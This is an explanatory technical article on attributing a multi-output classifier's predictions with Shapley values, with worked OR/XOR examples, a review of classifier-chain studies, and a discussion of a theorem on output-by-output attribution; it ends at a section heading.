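# Attributing a multi-output classifier's predictions to input features when the outputs depend on each other

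## What are dependent outputs, and how does a Shapley value credit a feature?

A multi-output classifier is a machine-learning model that makes several predictions about the same example. A photo-tagging model, for instance, receives a picture as a list of numbers called features, such as the average colour of each region. It then answers several yes-or-no questions about the picture, such as whether it shows a beach and whether it shows a sunset. More than one answer can be yes. When all the outputs are yes-or-no answers, researchers call the task multi-label classification and the correct answers labels.

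Feature attribution divides the credit for a single prediction among the input features. Shapley values, which come from game theory, are a popular way to do this. Attribution is harder when a classifier has several outputs and one prediction serves as an input to another. Warm colours at the top of a picture might raise the score for "beach" directly, or only by first raising the score for "sunset". Explaining each output separately can miss the indirect influence.

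### Marginal and conditional dependence

Two labels y1 and y2 are marginally dependent when P(y1, y2) differs from P(y1)·P(y2) over the whole population of examples. For example, if sunsets are common in beach photos, learning that a photo shows a sunset changes the odds that it shows a beach. The labels are conditionally dependent given the features x when P(y1, y2 | x) differs from P(y1 | x)·P(y2 | x), so knowing one label still helps you predict the other after you have looked at the features. *Learning label-label correlations in Extreme Multi-label Classification via Label Features* (2024) illustrates this with the search query "Jaguar". Pages about the car and pages about the animal are both plausible results from the query alone, so learning that one label applies adds information that isn't in the query.

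Neither kind of dependence implies the other. *On label dependence and loss minimization in multi-label classification* (Dembczyński, Waegeman and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with one binary feature. The two labels are always equal when the feature is 0 and always opposite when it is 1, and each label is 1 half the time either way. Given the feature, either label determines the other. Averaged over the feature, all four label combinations have probability 0.25, so the labels are independent. Conversely, two labels with the same probability P(y = 1 | x) but independent noise are conditionally independent, yet correlated across the population.

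The chain rule of probability lets one build up the joint distribution label by label:

P(y | x) = P(y1 | x) · P(y2 | x, y1) · … · P(ym | x, y1, …, ym−1)

This identity holds for every distribution and every ordering of the labels, and under conditional independence each factor reduces to P(yj | x). *Classifier Chains* (Read, Pfahringer and colleagues, 2021) includes a toy dataset that shows why the extra conditioning matters. Four of its eight training examples have the features (1,1), and of those, two have the labels (1,0) and two have (0,1). Each label on its own has probability 0.5, so multiplying the separate probabilities gives 0.25 to every combination, including (0,0) and (1,1), which never occur with these features. The chain rule gives the correct probability for (1,0), P(y1 = 1 | x) · P(y2 = 0 | x, y1 = 1) = 0.5 · 1 = 0.5.

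Labels that are fixed functions of the features, such as logical functions, are conditionally independent given the features, because every conditional probability is then 0 or 1. For example, let x1 and x2 be two fair coin flips, with OR as one label and XOR ("exactly one of the two") as the other. The labels are marginally dependent, because both equal 1 with probability 0.5, whereas the product of their separate probabilities is 0.75 · 0.5 = 0.375. Once x1 and x2 are known, both labels are determined, so learning one gives no further information about the other.

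### Separate classifiers and classifier chains

The simplest multi-output method trains a separate classifier for each label, and each one receives only the features. The literature calls it binary relevance. A classifier chain also has one classifier per label, but puts them in a row and gives each one the predictions of the classifiers before it as additional inputs. With two outputs:

ŷ1 = h1(x)

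ŷ2 = h2(x, ŷ1)

The hats mark predictions, not true labels. Relative to ŷ2, ŷ1 is an earlier output. Substituting the first line into the second gives ŷ2 = h2(x, h1(x)), so we could explain either of two functions. The last link, h2, takes the features and the earlier output. The whole-chain function takes only the features and recomputes ŷ1 whenever a feature changes. Both functions always give the same prediction, but they take different inputs, and an attribution method assigns credit to a function's inputs.

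Training usually uses the true labels, so h2 learns to predict y2 from (x, y1). At prediction time y1 is unknown, and the chain uses ŷ1 instead. The inputs to h2 therefore come from a somewhat different distribution than its training inputs, and a mistake in ŷ1 can cause a mistake in ŷ2. Some chains pass along a probability between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no, which preserves the first classifier's uncertainty.

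The order of the labels matters in practice because classifiers only approximate the probabilities in the chain rule, which holds for any order. On a dataset of songs labelled with six emotions, Read and colleagues found that swapping just the last two labels raised the Jaccard score (the overlap between predicted and true label sets, where 1 is perfect) from 0.52 to 0.54. Another order reached 0.57.

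### Why does an earlier prediction help?

Chains help even though ŷ1 is computed from x at prediction time and therefore adds no information about the example beyond what x contains. Researchers have two main explanations and disagree about how much of the benefit each accounts for.

One explanation is label dependence. Dembczyński, Cheng and Hüllermeier (2010), in *Bayes Optimal Multilabel Classification via Probabilistic Classifier Chains*, interpret a classifier chain as an application of the chain rule of probability, with h2 estimating P(y2 | x, y1). On this view, the earlier output coordinates the predictions. In the eight-example dataset above, separate classifiers find each label equally likely to be 0 or 1 and may well output (1,1), whereas a chain that predicts ŷ1 = 1 will then predict ŷ2 = 0.

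An ordinary chain coordinates the labels imperfectly because it fixes them one at a time and never revises them. Suppose the label combinations (0,0,1), (1,1,0) and (1,0,1) have probabilities 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. The chain starts with ŷ1 = 1, which has total probability 0.6, and ends at (1,1,0), although (0,0,1) is more likely. In a later paper, *An Analysis of Chaining in Multi-Label Classification*, Dembczyński, Waegeman and Hüllermeier describe this as a greedy search for the most probable combination. They prove that, even with perfect probability estimates, the chain's chance of getting a whole combination right can fall short of the best possible by ½ − 2^(−m) for m labels.

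If this explanation is right, coordination should help under subset 0/1 loss, which counts a prediction as wrong unless every label is right. It should not matter much under Hamming loss, the fraction of individual labels that are wrong, because predicting a single label as accurately as possible requires only P(yj | x). But Read and colleagues point out, from several empirical comparisons, that chains often beat separate classifiers under Hamming loss too.

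They argue that an earlier output can act like a hidden unit in a neural network, an intermediate quantity that lets the later classifier represent functions it otherwise could not. XOR is the standard example. A linear classifier on x1 and x2 cannot compute XOR because no straight line separates (1,0) and (0,1) from (0,0) and (1,1). With OR as a third input, it can, since 2·OR − x1 − x2 equals XOR on all four points. The OR and XOR labels are conditionally independent given x1 and x2, so the improvement cannot come from conditional dependence between them.

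*From Multi-label Learning to Cross-Domain Transfer* (Read, 2022) makes the same point with AND in place of OR, and adds that the order of the labels matters. A linear classifier for XOR needs AND before it in the chain, but statistical dependence is symmetric, so it cannot explain why one order works better than the other. *Multi-label Classification using Labels as Hidden Nodes* (2015) had already reported that several authors were questioning whether modelling label dependence improves predictions.

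The XOR case also makes conditional dependence harder to measure. *Classifier Chain Networks for Multi-Label Classification* (2024) proposes comparing two classifiers for the same label on unseen data, one that receives only the features and one that also receives the true values of the other labels. An improvement is meant to indicate conditional dependence, but the result also depends on the classifiers used. If both are linear and the label is XOR, giving the second one the OR label will improve it even though there is no conditional dependence.

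Experiments partly support both sides. In 2012, Dembczyński and colleagues compared chains with separate classifiers on four standard datasets, using logistic regression (a linear method) for every label. Roughly as the dependence explanation predicts, the chain got fewer whole combinations wrong on all four datasets but had a higher Hamming loss on three. On a dataset of yeast genes with 14 labels, the chain got 79.0% of whole combinations wrong, compared with 84.1% for separate classifiers, but its Hamming loss was 21.4%, compared with 19.8%.

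Even so, the same study suggests that much of the benefit of chaining may come from the larger set of functions a chain can represent. One reason it gives is that non-linear classifiers generally did well. On photo scenes, switching from logistic regression to a non-linear rule learner cut the Hamming loss from 13.4% to 8.8% for the chain and from 10.1% to 9.1% for separate classifiers. The chain of rule learners still got fewer whole combinations wrong than separate rule learners on all four datasets, which suggests that extra expressiveness doesn't explain all of the benefit, though the gap on the song data was well within the margin of error.

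In experiments that Read and colleagues review, Senge and colleagues instead varied the labels used to train the chains. Chains trained on true labels did better under subset 0/1 loss, and chains trained on predicted labels did better under Hamming loss. Probably both mechanisms are real, and which one appears depends on the score. There may be others. Read simulated ten unrelated regression tasks and found that chains of linear regressions were slightly more accurate than separate ones, even though a chain of linear functions is still linear and there was no dependence to exploit.

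This dispute matters less for attribution than one might expect. If h2 has learned to rely on ŷ1, a feature that changes ŷ1 can also change ŷ2, whatever made ŷ1 useful in training. The model's outputs can therefore depend on each other even if the labels in the data are conditionally independent.

### The Shapley value

Shapley values answer a question about teams. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, use the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Let N be the set of all d employees, and let v(S) be the profit when only the group S turns up. How much of the full profit should each employee get? The Shapley value of employee i is

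φi = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all groups S that do not include i. The square bracket holds the difference i makes on joining S. The factorials have a simple meaning: let the employees arrive one at a time, record how much v changes when i walks in, and average over all d! orders of arrival. With two players there are only two orders, and the formula becomes

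φ1 = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1,2}) − v({2})]

and likewise for φ2. The number of groups doubles with each additional player, so exact calculation soon becomes impractical and software relies on approximations or on shortcuts for particular types of model.

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) lists them for feature attribution:

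- Efficiency: the credits sum to v(N) − v(∅), so nothing is left over or handed out twice.
- Symmetry: two players who make the same difference to every group get the same credit.
- Dummy: a player who never makes any difference gets zero.
- Additivity: if a game is the sum of two games, each player's credit is the sum of that player's credits in the two.

*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) states that additivity extends to weighted sums, so doubling all of a game's payoffs doubles each feature's credit.

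### What does the model predict when some inputs are unknown?

In feature attribution, the players are the model's inputs and the payoff is its prediction f(x). Computing v(S) requires a prediction from only the inputs in S, but most models need all their inputs. An attribution method therefore needs a value function, a rule for what the model predicts when only those inputs are known. There are three common choices.

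The first compares the explained example x with a baseline, a single background example b. Inputs in S take their values from x, the rest take theirs from b, and v(S) is the model's output on the resulting mixture.

The marginal value function averages that output over many baselines from a background distribution, usually the training data. The unknown inputs vary as they do in the background data, regardless of the known inputs. Because of additivity, marginal Shapley values are the average of the baseline Shapley values.

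The conditional value function is E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], the average prediction over examples that share the known values. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines the widely used SHAP values with this function, then approximates it with the marginal version by assuming that features are independent. The two versions are equal when that assumption holds.

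When features are not independent, the marginal and conditional rules can give quite different answers. Suppose the model is f(x) = x1, where x1 is a fair coin and x2 is always an exact copy of x1. For the input (1,1), the prediction exceeds its average by 0.5. The marginal rule gives all of this to x1 and nothing to x2. Under the conditional rule, knowing either feature reveals the other, so v({1}) = v({2}) = 1 and each gets 0.25. The conditional rule credits x2 even though the model never uses it. This does not break the dummy axiom because, as Chen and colleagues stress, the axioms constrain the game, and x2 does make a difference in the conditional game. They cite a mortality model that had no access to body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still gave body mass index high importance because it correlates with inputs the model did use.

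Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, conclude from cases like this that the marginal rule is right, because finding out what an input does inside a model requires changing that input and leaving the others alone. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) adds the practical objection that conditional values are very sensitive to sparse data. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland object to the marginal rule because it tests the model on combinations of inputs that never occur, which can give highly correlated features implausibly large credits.

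The field has not settled on a default. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional form standard, while *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a popular tool for tree-based models, use the marginal form by default. Chen and colleagues treat the two as answers to different questions, with the marginal form describing the function the model computes and the conditional form describing the information its predictions reflect. That seems right, but a classifier chain still requires a choice between them. The last link's inputs include ŷ1, which h1 computes from the features, so these inputs are generally dependent even when the features are independent.

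### A worked case: x1 OR x2

Let x1 and x2 be independent fair coins, let the model output x1 OR x2, and explain the example (1,0), for which the output is 1. Since the coins are independent, the marginal and conditional rules give the same four values:

- v(∅) = 0.75, because three of the four coin combinations make OR true.
- v({1}) = 1, because x1 = 1 settles the matter.
- v({2}) = 0.5, because with x2 = 0 the output is whatever x1 turns out to be.
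- v({1,2}) = 1, the actual prediction.

The two-player formula then gives

φ1 = ½ (1 − 0.75) + ½ (1 − 0.5) = 0.125 + 0.25 = +0.375

φ2 = ½ (0.5 − 0.75) + ½ (1 − 1) = −0.125 + 0 = −0.125

The credits sum to 0.25, which is 1 − 0.75, as efficiency requires. The credit for x2 is negative, even though the output would be 1 whatever x2 was, because learning that x2 = 0 while x1 is still unknown lowers the expected output from 0.75 to 0.5. If x1 is already known, learning x2 changes nothing.

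The same numbers come out of the baseline rule, averaged over the four equally likely baselines:

| Baseline (x1, x2) | Output at baseline | Credit to x1 | Credit to x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.375 | −0.125 |

All of the negative credit comes from the baseline (0,1). Its output is 1, the same as for the explained example, so the two features' credits must sum to zero. If x2 changes to 0 first, the output drops to 0, and changing x1 to 1 then brings it back to 1. If x1 changes first, the output stays at 1 throughout.

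## What does attributing each output separately leave out?

Suppose a classifier chain first predicts whether a patient is obese, then uses that prediction to help predict psoriasis, a chronic skin disease. *Shapley Chains* (Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce the problem of missing credit. The features are genetics, environment, exercise and diet, all associated with both conditions. But obesity predicts psoriasis so well that, once the chain has predicted obesity, exercise and diet may add no further information. They then get no credit for the psoriasis prediction, and a doctor might conclude that psoriasis comes mainly from genes and environment, which the patient can't change. Yet a change in diet could change the obesity prediction and, through it, the psoriasis prediction.

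This is an illustration. Ayad and colleagues did not fit the chain to real patients, and the zeros for exercise and diet are assumptions.

A feature's indirect contribution to an output is the credit it gets for influencing that output through an earlier output. Its direct contribution is the credit for the rest of its influence. In the illustration, exercise and diet contribute to psoriasis only indirectly.

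### Four meanings of "separately"

Ayad and colleagues expect these zeros when an analyst applies SHAP to each output separately. That description fits at least four procedures, and they don't all give zeros:

- Train a separate classifier for each output on the features alone, and explain each classifier.
- Keep the chain and explain its last link, with the earlier outputs as inputs alongside the features.
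- Keep the chain and explain the whole-chain function, which has only the features as inputs.
- Explain each output of a neural network whose outputs share hidden layers but do not feed each other.

Some invented numbers show how the first three can differ. Leave out environment, and let g, a and d equal 1 for a patient with genetic risk, little physical activity and a poor diet respectively. Each is an independent fair coin. The chain computes an obesity score and then a psoriasis score:

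ŷ1 = 0.5a + 0.5d

ŷ2 = 0.4g + 0.6ŷ1

For a linear function, the marginal Shapley value of an input is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. Changing the input has the same effect whatever the other inputs are, so the order in which inputs are added doesn't matter. An inactive patient with a poor diet and no genetic risk has an obesity score of 1 and a psoriasis score of 0.6, which is 0.1 above average. In the last link, predicted obesity gets 0.6 · (1 − 0.5) = +0.3, genetics gets 0.4 · (0 − 0.5) = −0.2, and activity and diet get 0.

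Substituting the first equation into the second gives the whole-chain function, ŷ2 = 0.4g + 0.3a + 0.3d. Now activity and diet get +0.15 each, and genetics still gets −0.2.

A separate linear model, trained on the three features to predict the same psoriasis score, would learn this formula and give the same credits. It doesn't receive the obesity prediction as an input, so it uses the features that predict obesity. The zeros in the illustration therefore make most sense as an explanation of the last link. Separate classifiers can also lose indirect contributions, but only if they fail to learn the relationship from the features alone.

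### AND, OR and XOR, worked exactly

Separate attributions fail for XOR. Let x1 and x2 be independent fair coins, and let a chain predict OR and AND from them. Its last link then computes XOR as OR − AND, which is correct for all four combinations of the coins. For the example (1,0), OR is 1 and AND is 0, so XOR is 1. This is 0.5 above XOR's average, so there is 0.5 of credit to distribute.

We first train a separate logistic regression to predict XOR from x1 and x2. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. Half of the examples with x1 = 1 have XOR = 1, and so do half of those with x1 = 0, so x1 alone doesn't help predict XOR, and the same is true of x2. With both weights at zero and a predicted probability of 0.5 everywhere, the slope of the training loss is therefore zero in every direction. The loss is convex (bowl-shaped), so no other weights give a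 lower loss. The value function equals 0.5 whichever features are known, so both features get an attribution of 0. Ayad and colleagues found the same zeros with trained classifiers.

These zeros are accurate for the separate logistic regression, which ignores both features, but they don't apply to the chain. For (1,0), the logistic regression outputs 0.5 and the chain outputs 1. A two-level decision tree can represent XOR, and if it replaced the logistic regression, each feature would get 0.25. The attributions for separate classifiers therefore depend on the kind of classifier the analyst picks, and not on the chain.

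Next, explain the last link under the marginal rule. It is linear, so the formula from the psoriasis example applies:

φ(OR) = 1 · (1 − 0.75) = +0.25

φ(AND) = −1 · (0 − 0.25) = +0.25

AND gets positive credit because it is false here, and a false AND makes XOR more likely. The last link uses x1 and x2 only through OR and AND, so x1 and x2 themselves get 0.

The last step is to explain the whole-chain function. XOR is equally likely to be 0 or 1 unless both coins are known, so v(∅) = v({1}) = v({2}) = 0.5, while v({1,2}) = 1. Each feature gets ½ · 0 + ½ · 0.5 = 0.25.

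| Function explained | Output at (1,0) | x1 | x2 | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate logistic regression | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | not an input | not an input |
| Last link | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Whole-chain function | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | not an input | not an input |

Neither the separate logistic regression nor the last link's attribution shows the features' indirect contributions. The logistic regression never learned XOR. The last link's attribution assigns all 0.5 of the credit to OR and AND but doesn't trace it back to the features. The whole-chain attribution does credit the features, but it doesn't show that all of their influence passed through OR and AND.

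### Different last links, same whole-chain credits

Other last links also compute XOR correctly, and swapping one for another leaves the whole-chain function unchanged. The credits in the last link can change a great deal, as these marginal Shapley values for (1,0) show:

| Last link | x1 | x2 | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR − AND | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2·OR − x1 − x2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
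| x1 + x2 − 2·AND | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Whole-chain attribution gives x1 and x2 0.25 each in all four chains, even though the features act only through earlier outputs in the first chain and only directly in the last. It cannot distinguish these cases because it depends only on how the final output varies with the features.

Last-link attribution distinguishes them, but its feature credits can mislead anyone who reads them as the features' full influence. With the link 2·OR − x1 − x2, x1 gets −0.5 because setting x1 to 1 lowers the XOR output if OR stays fixed. But in the chain, setting x1 to 1 when x2 is 0 also turns OR on, and the output rises from 0 to 1. Leaving out an indirect contribution can therefore shrink a feature's apparent influence or reverse its sign.

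These last-link credits also depend on the marginal rule, which allows impossible inputs such as x1 = 1 with OR = 0. Under the conditional rule, knowing both coins determines XOR, even if the link only uses OR and AND. Calculating the credits from all 16 sets of known inputs then gives 7/72 (about 0.10) to each feature and 11/72 (about 0.15) to each earlier output.

The conditional rule gives the same four numbers for each last link in the table, because all four links give the same output on every combination of inputs that can occur and the rule uses only those combinations. Its credits therefore can't show whether a feature acted directly, even though they may appear to include part of the indirect contribution.

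### Networks with shared layers

Many multi-output models are not chains. A multitask neural network typically computes a set of hidden values from the features, then computes every output from those hidden values:

ŷ1 = g1(h(x))

ŷ2 = g2(h(x))

Here ŷ1 and ŷ2 may be strongly correlated, and training on one label may have changed how the network predicts the other, but the network does not use either output to compute the other. Explaining ŷ2 as a function of the features therefore omits no indirect contribution of the kind described for chains.

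One could build such a network for the logical functions, with one hidden unit computing OR and another computing AND. One output would copy the OR unit, a second would copy the AND unit, and a third would subtract AND from OR to give XOR. The arithmetic is the same as in the chain, and the features again get 0.25 each for XOR. But if someone overwrites the OR output with a 0, XOR falls to 0 in the chain and stays at 1 in the network, because the network computes XOR from the hidden OR unit and not from the OR output.

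*Deep learning-enhanced QSAR modeling for predicting developmental neurotoxicity* (2026) applies SHAP to a network of this kind that predicts several toxicity-related properties of chemicals. Single-task networks performed better, but the study explained the multitask network because its shared layers were meant to learn patterns common to the tasks. Comparing SHAP values across tasks can show which chemical features matter for several of them. It can't show one predicted property influencing another, because the network has no connections from one output to another.

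Analysts may still want to know how the outcomes are related. *Predicting Cirrhotic Patients' Transition From Compensated to Decompensated Stage* (2026) uses a multitask model of liver disease and reports both a SHAP analysis and a separate analysis of how the symptoms of decompensation depend on each other.

### What published studies do

In *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction*, Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) write that SHAP values are routinely computed independently for each output, and they prove that the Shapley axioms require output-by-output attribution. Their proof does not determine which function to explain for each output.

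Some researchers train a separate model for each outcome, even when they expect the outcomes to be related. Chen, Rui and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-label auxiliary decision-making model for pharmacotherapy of ischemic stroke*, describe "intricate interdependencies between drug classes" and criticise earlier models for ignoring correlations between them. Yet they train eight separate classifiers, one per drug class, on the records of 7,335 stroke patients. For each classifier, they list the five most important features, using its feature importance scores rather than Shapley values. No classifier receives another's prediction, so the lists leave out no links between outputs in these models. But if doctors prescribe one drug partly because they have prescribed another, the lists won't show it.

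*Data-driven prioritization of high-risk individuals for weight loss interventions* (2026) takes a similar approach to 18 obesity-related outcomes. It frames them as a multi-label problem, builds a separate model for each outcome, and measures a feature's importance by leaving it out. It then averages these scores across outcomes to choose a shared set of 20 features.

Using separate classifiers as stand-ins for a chain would be risky, even if they made nearly the same predictions. *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (White, 2026) compared six kinds of multi-label classifier on five datasets, including separate random forests and an ensemble of ten classifier chains. The classifiers largely agreed on their predictions but relied on different features when no single feature dominated.

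White's explanation method, FLEX, needs only the features and a model's final predictions, so for a chain it approximates the whole-chain function. It fits a linear rule for each label, starting from the difference between the average features of examples with and without that label. FLEX would miss XOR for a different reason. Examples with XOR = 1 and XOR = 0 have the same average features, (0.5, 0.5), so FLEX would give x1 and x2 zero weight even though the chain predicts XOR perfectly.

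An analyst using SHAP on a classifier chain can explain either the whole chain or only its last link, and the code for the two may differ by a single line. The documentation for *ClassifierChain*, in the Python library scikit-learn, describes a prediction function that takes only the features. Passing this function to SHAP explains the whole chain. The chain also stores its individual classifiers, and passing the last one to SHAP explains the last link, provided the analyst supplies the earlier predictions as extra columns.

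Indirect contributions also depend on what the chain passes from one classifier to the next. By default, scikit-learn passes yes-or-no predictions. If a feature raises the first classifier's probability from 0.6 to 0.9, the next classifier receives a 1 either way, so the change has no indirect effect. If the chain passes probabilities instead, the same change can alter the later prediction.

An early study, *Interpretation of multi-label classification models using shapley values* (Chen, 2021), shows why it matters to report which function SHAP was applied to. The study applied SHAP one label at a time to separate random forests, a classifier chain of random forests, and a nearest-neighbour method. On a food-truck dataset with 21 features and 12 labels, the four most important features were almost identical for the separate forests and the chain, but the nearest-neighbour method ranked the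 features quite differently.

This does not necessarily mean that chaining barely changes the explanation. Chen does not specify whether SHAP received the whole chain or its individual links, so it is unclear whether the chain's scores include indirect contributions. The separate classifiers also used trees up to 15 levels deep, while the chain's trees had at most 3 levels. The rankings use average absolute Shapley values, which would hide a change of sign like the one in the XOR example.

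In *Improving bovine disease detection through multilabel classification*, Nadeem, Ul Haque and colleagues (2025) built a longer chain that predicts calving, oestrus, mastitis, acidosis and lameness in dairy cows, in that order. The lameness classifier receives four behavioural features, such as eating time, and the four earlier predictions. Before training the chain, they ranked the features with four methods. Time spent in the barn's alleys ranked first in three of them, and eating time ranked first in the other. Because these rankings don't use the trained chain, they can't show how much of eating time's influence on predicted lameness passes through predicted mastitis or acidosis.

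In *Multioutput Machine Learning Model for Predicting Postoperative Outcomes After Liposuction*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) explain each model in a chain separately, and their study shows what this leaves out. They used data from 7,804 patients in South Korea. Their chain predicts a patient's weight after surgery and then uses it to predict the circumference of the treated body part. The outputs are numbers instead of yes-or-no answers, but the structure is the same as in a two-label classifier chain.

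Lee and colleagues ran SHAP on each link. In the first, weight before surgery was the main predictor of weight after surgery. In the second, the important inputs included predicted weight, circumference before surgery, treatment site and surgical technique. They did not divide predicted weight's credit among the features that produced it. Weight before surgery may therefore affect predicted circumference substantially through predicted weight, but the second set of SHAP values would not attribute that effect to weight before surgery.

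They also removed four features in turn and measured the loss of accuracy. Removing a feature from the whole chain would remove both its direct and indirect influence, but weight before surgery was not one of the four.

Lee and colleagues take the importance of predicted weight as further evidence that the two outcomes are related. This importance shows that the second link uses predicted weight, but perhaps only as a summary of the patient's features.

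The attributions also depend on the order of the chain. When the researchers predicted circumference first, the typical error on new patients was almost the same (a root mean square error of 2.394, compared with 2.356 for the order they chose). In that reversed chain, predicted weight is not an input to the circumference model, so all the credit for circumference would go to the patient's features.

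## Can one Shapley value cover all the outputs together?

Biccari and colleagues prove that a rule that explains all the outputs at once and lets one output affect the credits for another cannot satisfy all four Shapley axioms. One might want such a rule because explaining each output separately can lose indirect contributions.

They treat the m outputs as a single payoff, so v(S) is a vector of m numbers, shifted so that v(∅) is zero. Each feature's credit is then also a vector, with one number per output. The axioms stay the same, except that two payoffs or credits are equal only if they match in every output. Efficiency, for example, now requires the credits to add up to the change in each output, and not just to the change in some overall total. The theorem is that any rule satisfying the four axioms must give feature i the credit

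Φi(v) = (φi(v1), …, φi(vm))

where vk is the game for output k and φi is the ordinary Shapley value. In other words, each output's credits depend on that output alone.

Other rules are possible for vector outputs. Take OR and XOR of two fair coins and explain the example (1,0). The whole-chain credits of x1 and x2 are 0.375 and −0.125 for OR, and 0.25 each for XOR. Suppose a rule adds half of each feature's OR credit to its XOR credit because OR helps to predict XOR. The XOR credits become 0.4375 and 0.1875, which sum to 0.625. But XOR is only 0.5 above its average, so the rule breaks efficiency. Subtracting the excess equally from all features would restore efficiency, but could give nonzero credit to a feature that affects neither output.

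### A short proof

The proof uses unanimity games. Such a game pays a fixed vector w once every player in some set T is present, and nothing before that. The axioms leave only one way to divide w:

- Players outside T never make a difference, so by the dummy axiom they get zero.
- Players in T are interchangeable, so by symmetry they all get the same vector a.
- By efficiency, |T| · a = w, so each player in T gets w/|T|.

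If w is zero for some output, every player's credit for that output is zero too.

Every game is a sum of unanimity games, one for each non-empty set T of players. The payoff of T's game, wT, is v(T) minus the payoffs of all the smaller sets inside T, so the payoffs are calculated from single players upward. *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (2026) gives the single-output version, in which this decomposition is unique and each member of T gets 1/|T| of wT. By additivity, feature i's total credit is the sum of wT/|T| over all sets T that contain i. Each output's wT is calculated without the other outputs' payoffs, so its credits don't depend on them.

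For OR and XOR at (1,0), the payoffs are:

| Set T | v(T) for (OR, XOR) | wT |
|---|---|---|
| {x1} | (0.25, 0) | (0.25, 0) |
| {x2} | (−0.25, 0) | (−0.25, 0) |
| {x1, x2} | (0.25, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.5) |

So x1 gets (0.25, 0) + ½ (0.25, 0.5) = (0.375, 0.25), and x2 gets (−0.25, 0) + ½ (0.25, 0.5) = (−0.125, 0.25), the same credits as before.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem takes the value function v as given. If v comes from the whole-chain function, the credits satisfy all four axioms and still include indirect contributions, as the credits of 0.25 each do in the OR − AND chain.

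In a chain, credits computed separately for each output reflect the influence of one output on another if the value function includes that influence, but they don't show how much of a feature's credit came from it. Biccari and colleagues' conclusion that "attribution cannot reflect inter-output dependencies without abandoning classical fairness axioms" is therefore too strong for chains.

Correlations between features also enter through the value function. Suppose one output is b1x1 + b2x2, and the features have mean 0, variance 1, correlation ρ and a joint normal distribution. Under the conditional rule, the credit for x1 is

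φ1 = b1x1 + ½ρ(b2x1 − b1x2)

The value of x2 now affects the credit for x1. But a second output with different weights would not change that credit, however strongly the two outputs were correlated.

The theorem also does not rule out passing credit back from an earlier output to the features, as Ayad and colleagues do. Their method starts from the last link, where the earlier output is itself a player. Two chains can have the same whole-chain function but different last links, so the method can give them different credits even though the game among the features is the same. The theorem covers only rules whose credits depend on that game alone. Passing credit back can still break an axiom if one judges the result as an explanation of the whole-chain function. For instance, it can credit a feature that never changes the final output.

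The theorem excludes only rules that mix outputs and keep all four axioms. Biccari and colleagues describe the result as conditional. They suggest that a joint rule could require efficiency only for a weighted total of the outputs, give up additivity, or rank some outputs above others. For single-output games, *Symmetries of Quasi-Values* (2012) cites, for each axiom, a rule that violates it but satisfies the other three, so dropping any one axiom allows new rules.

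White's FLEX method already explains labels jointly without using the Shapley axioms. Its weights for a label depend partly on an estimate of how the features vary among examples with the same label. FLEX pools this estimate across labels, so changing the predictions for one label can change the weights for another.

White compared pooled with separate estimates as explanations of separate random forests. Pooling reproduced the forests' predictions better on four of five datasets. On a set of emails with 53 labels, it raised the AUC (a score where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) from 0.814 to 0.994. On the fifth dataset, it lowered the AUC from 0.999 to 0.980. White attributes the improvement to scarce data, since the emails had 1,001 features but only 64 positive examples per label on average. The improvement can't come from capturing one output's influence on another, because the forests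 do not use each other's predictions.

### The experiment on age, metabolic risk and sex

Biccari and colleagues also ran an experiment on 15,931 samples with 75 inputs, mainly blood and other clinical measurements. The outputs were age, sex and MetSCORE, a metabolic risk score based on blood metabolites. After removing highly correlated inputs, they trained one neural network to predict all three outputs from shared hidden layers. They also trained a separate network of the same design for each output. They then estimated SHAP values with DeepExplainer, an approximation for neural networks, and compared feature importance in the joint and separate networks.

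| Output | Accuracy, joint network | Accuracy, separate network | Cosine similarity of importances | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | R² = 0.621 | R² = 0.653 | 0.987 | 0.946 |
| MetSCORE | R² = 0.812 | R² = 0.817 | 0.995 | 0.900 |
| Sex | 94.85% correct | 94.98% correct | 0.974 | 0.864 |

R² is the share of the variation that a model explains. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of importances are proportional, and it depends mostly on the largest entries. Rank correlation depends on every position in the ranking, so reshuffling minor features lowers it more. The joint network took 89 seconds to train, and the three separate networks took 249 seconds in total. On this dataset, the joint network was faster to train and had much the same explanations, but it predicted age somewhat less accurately.

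The agreement does not test the theorem, because the theorem is about the credits for a single model and the experiment compares models from different training runs. If the separate age network had relied on different blood measurements, the importances would have disagreed and the theorem would still hold. SHAP also calculates each output's credits from that output alone, so its results have the form the theorem requires for any model and data. A more relevant check would change how the joint network predicts sex, leave its age predictions unchanged, and confirm that the age credits stay the same. But this would only check the software, since the theorem has already been proved.

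A second result in the same study is more relevant to the agreement. If two models' predictions never differ by more than ε, the credits they give any feature differ by at most 2ε. For example, if two age models' predictions are always within one year of each other, their credits for any feature are within two years of each other. Biccari and colleagues attribute the similar importances to this stability, but they do not report the largest difference between the networks' predictions. The bound may also be too loose to explain the similar rankings, because a feature can rank fairly high with an average credit well below 2ε.

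### Explaining the probability of a whole label set

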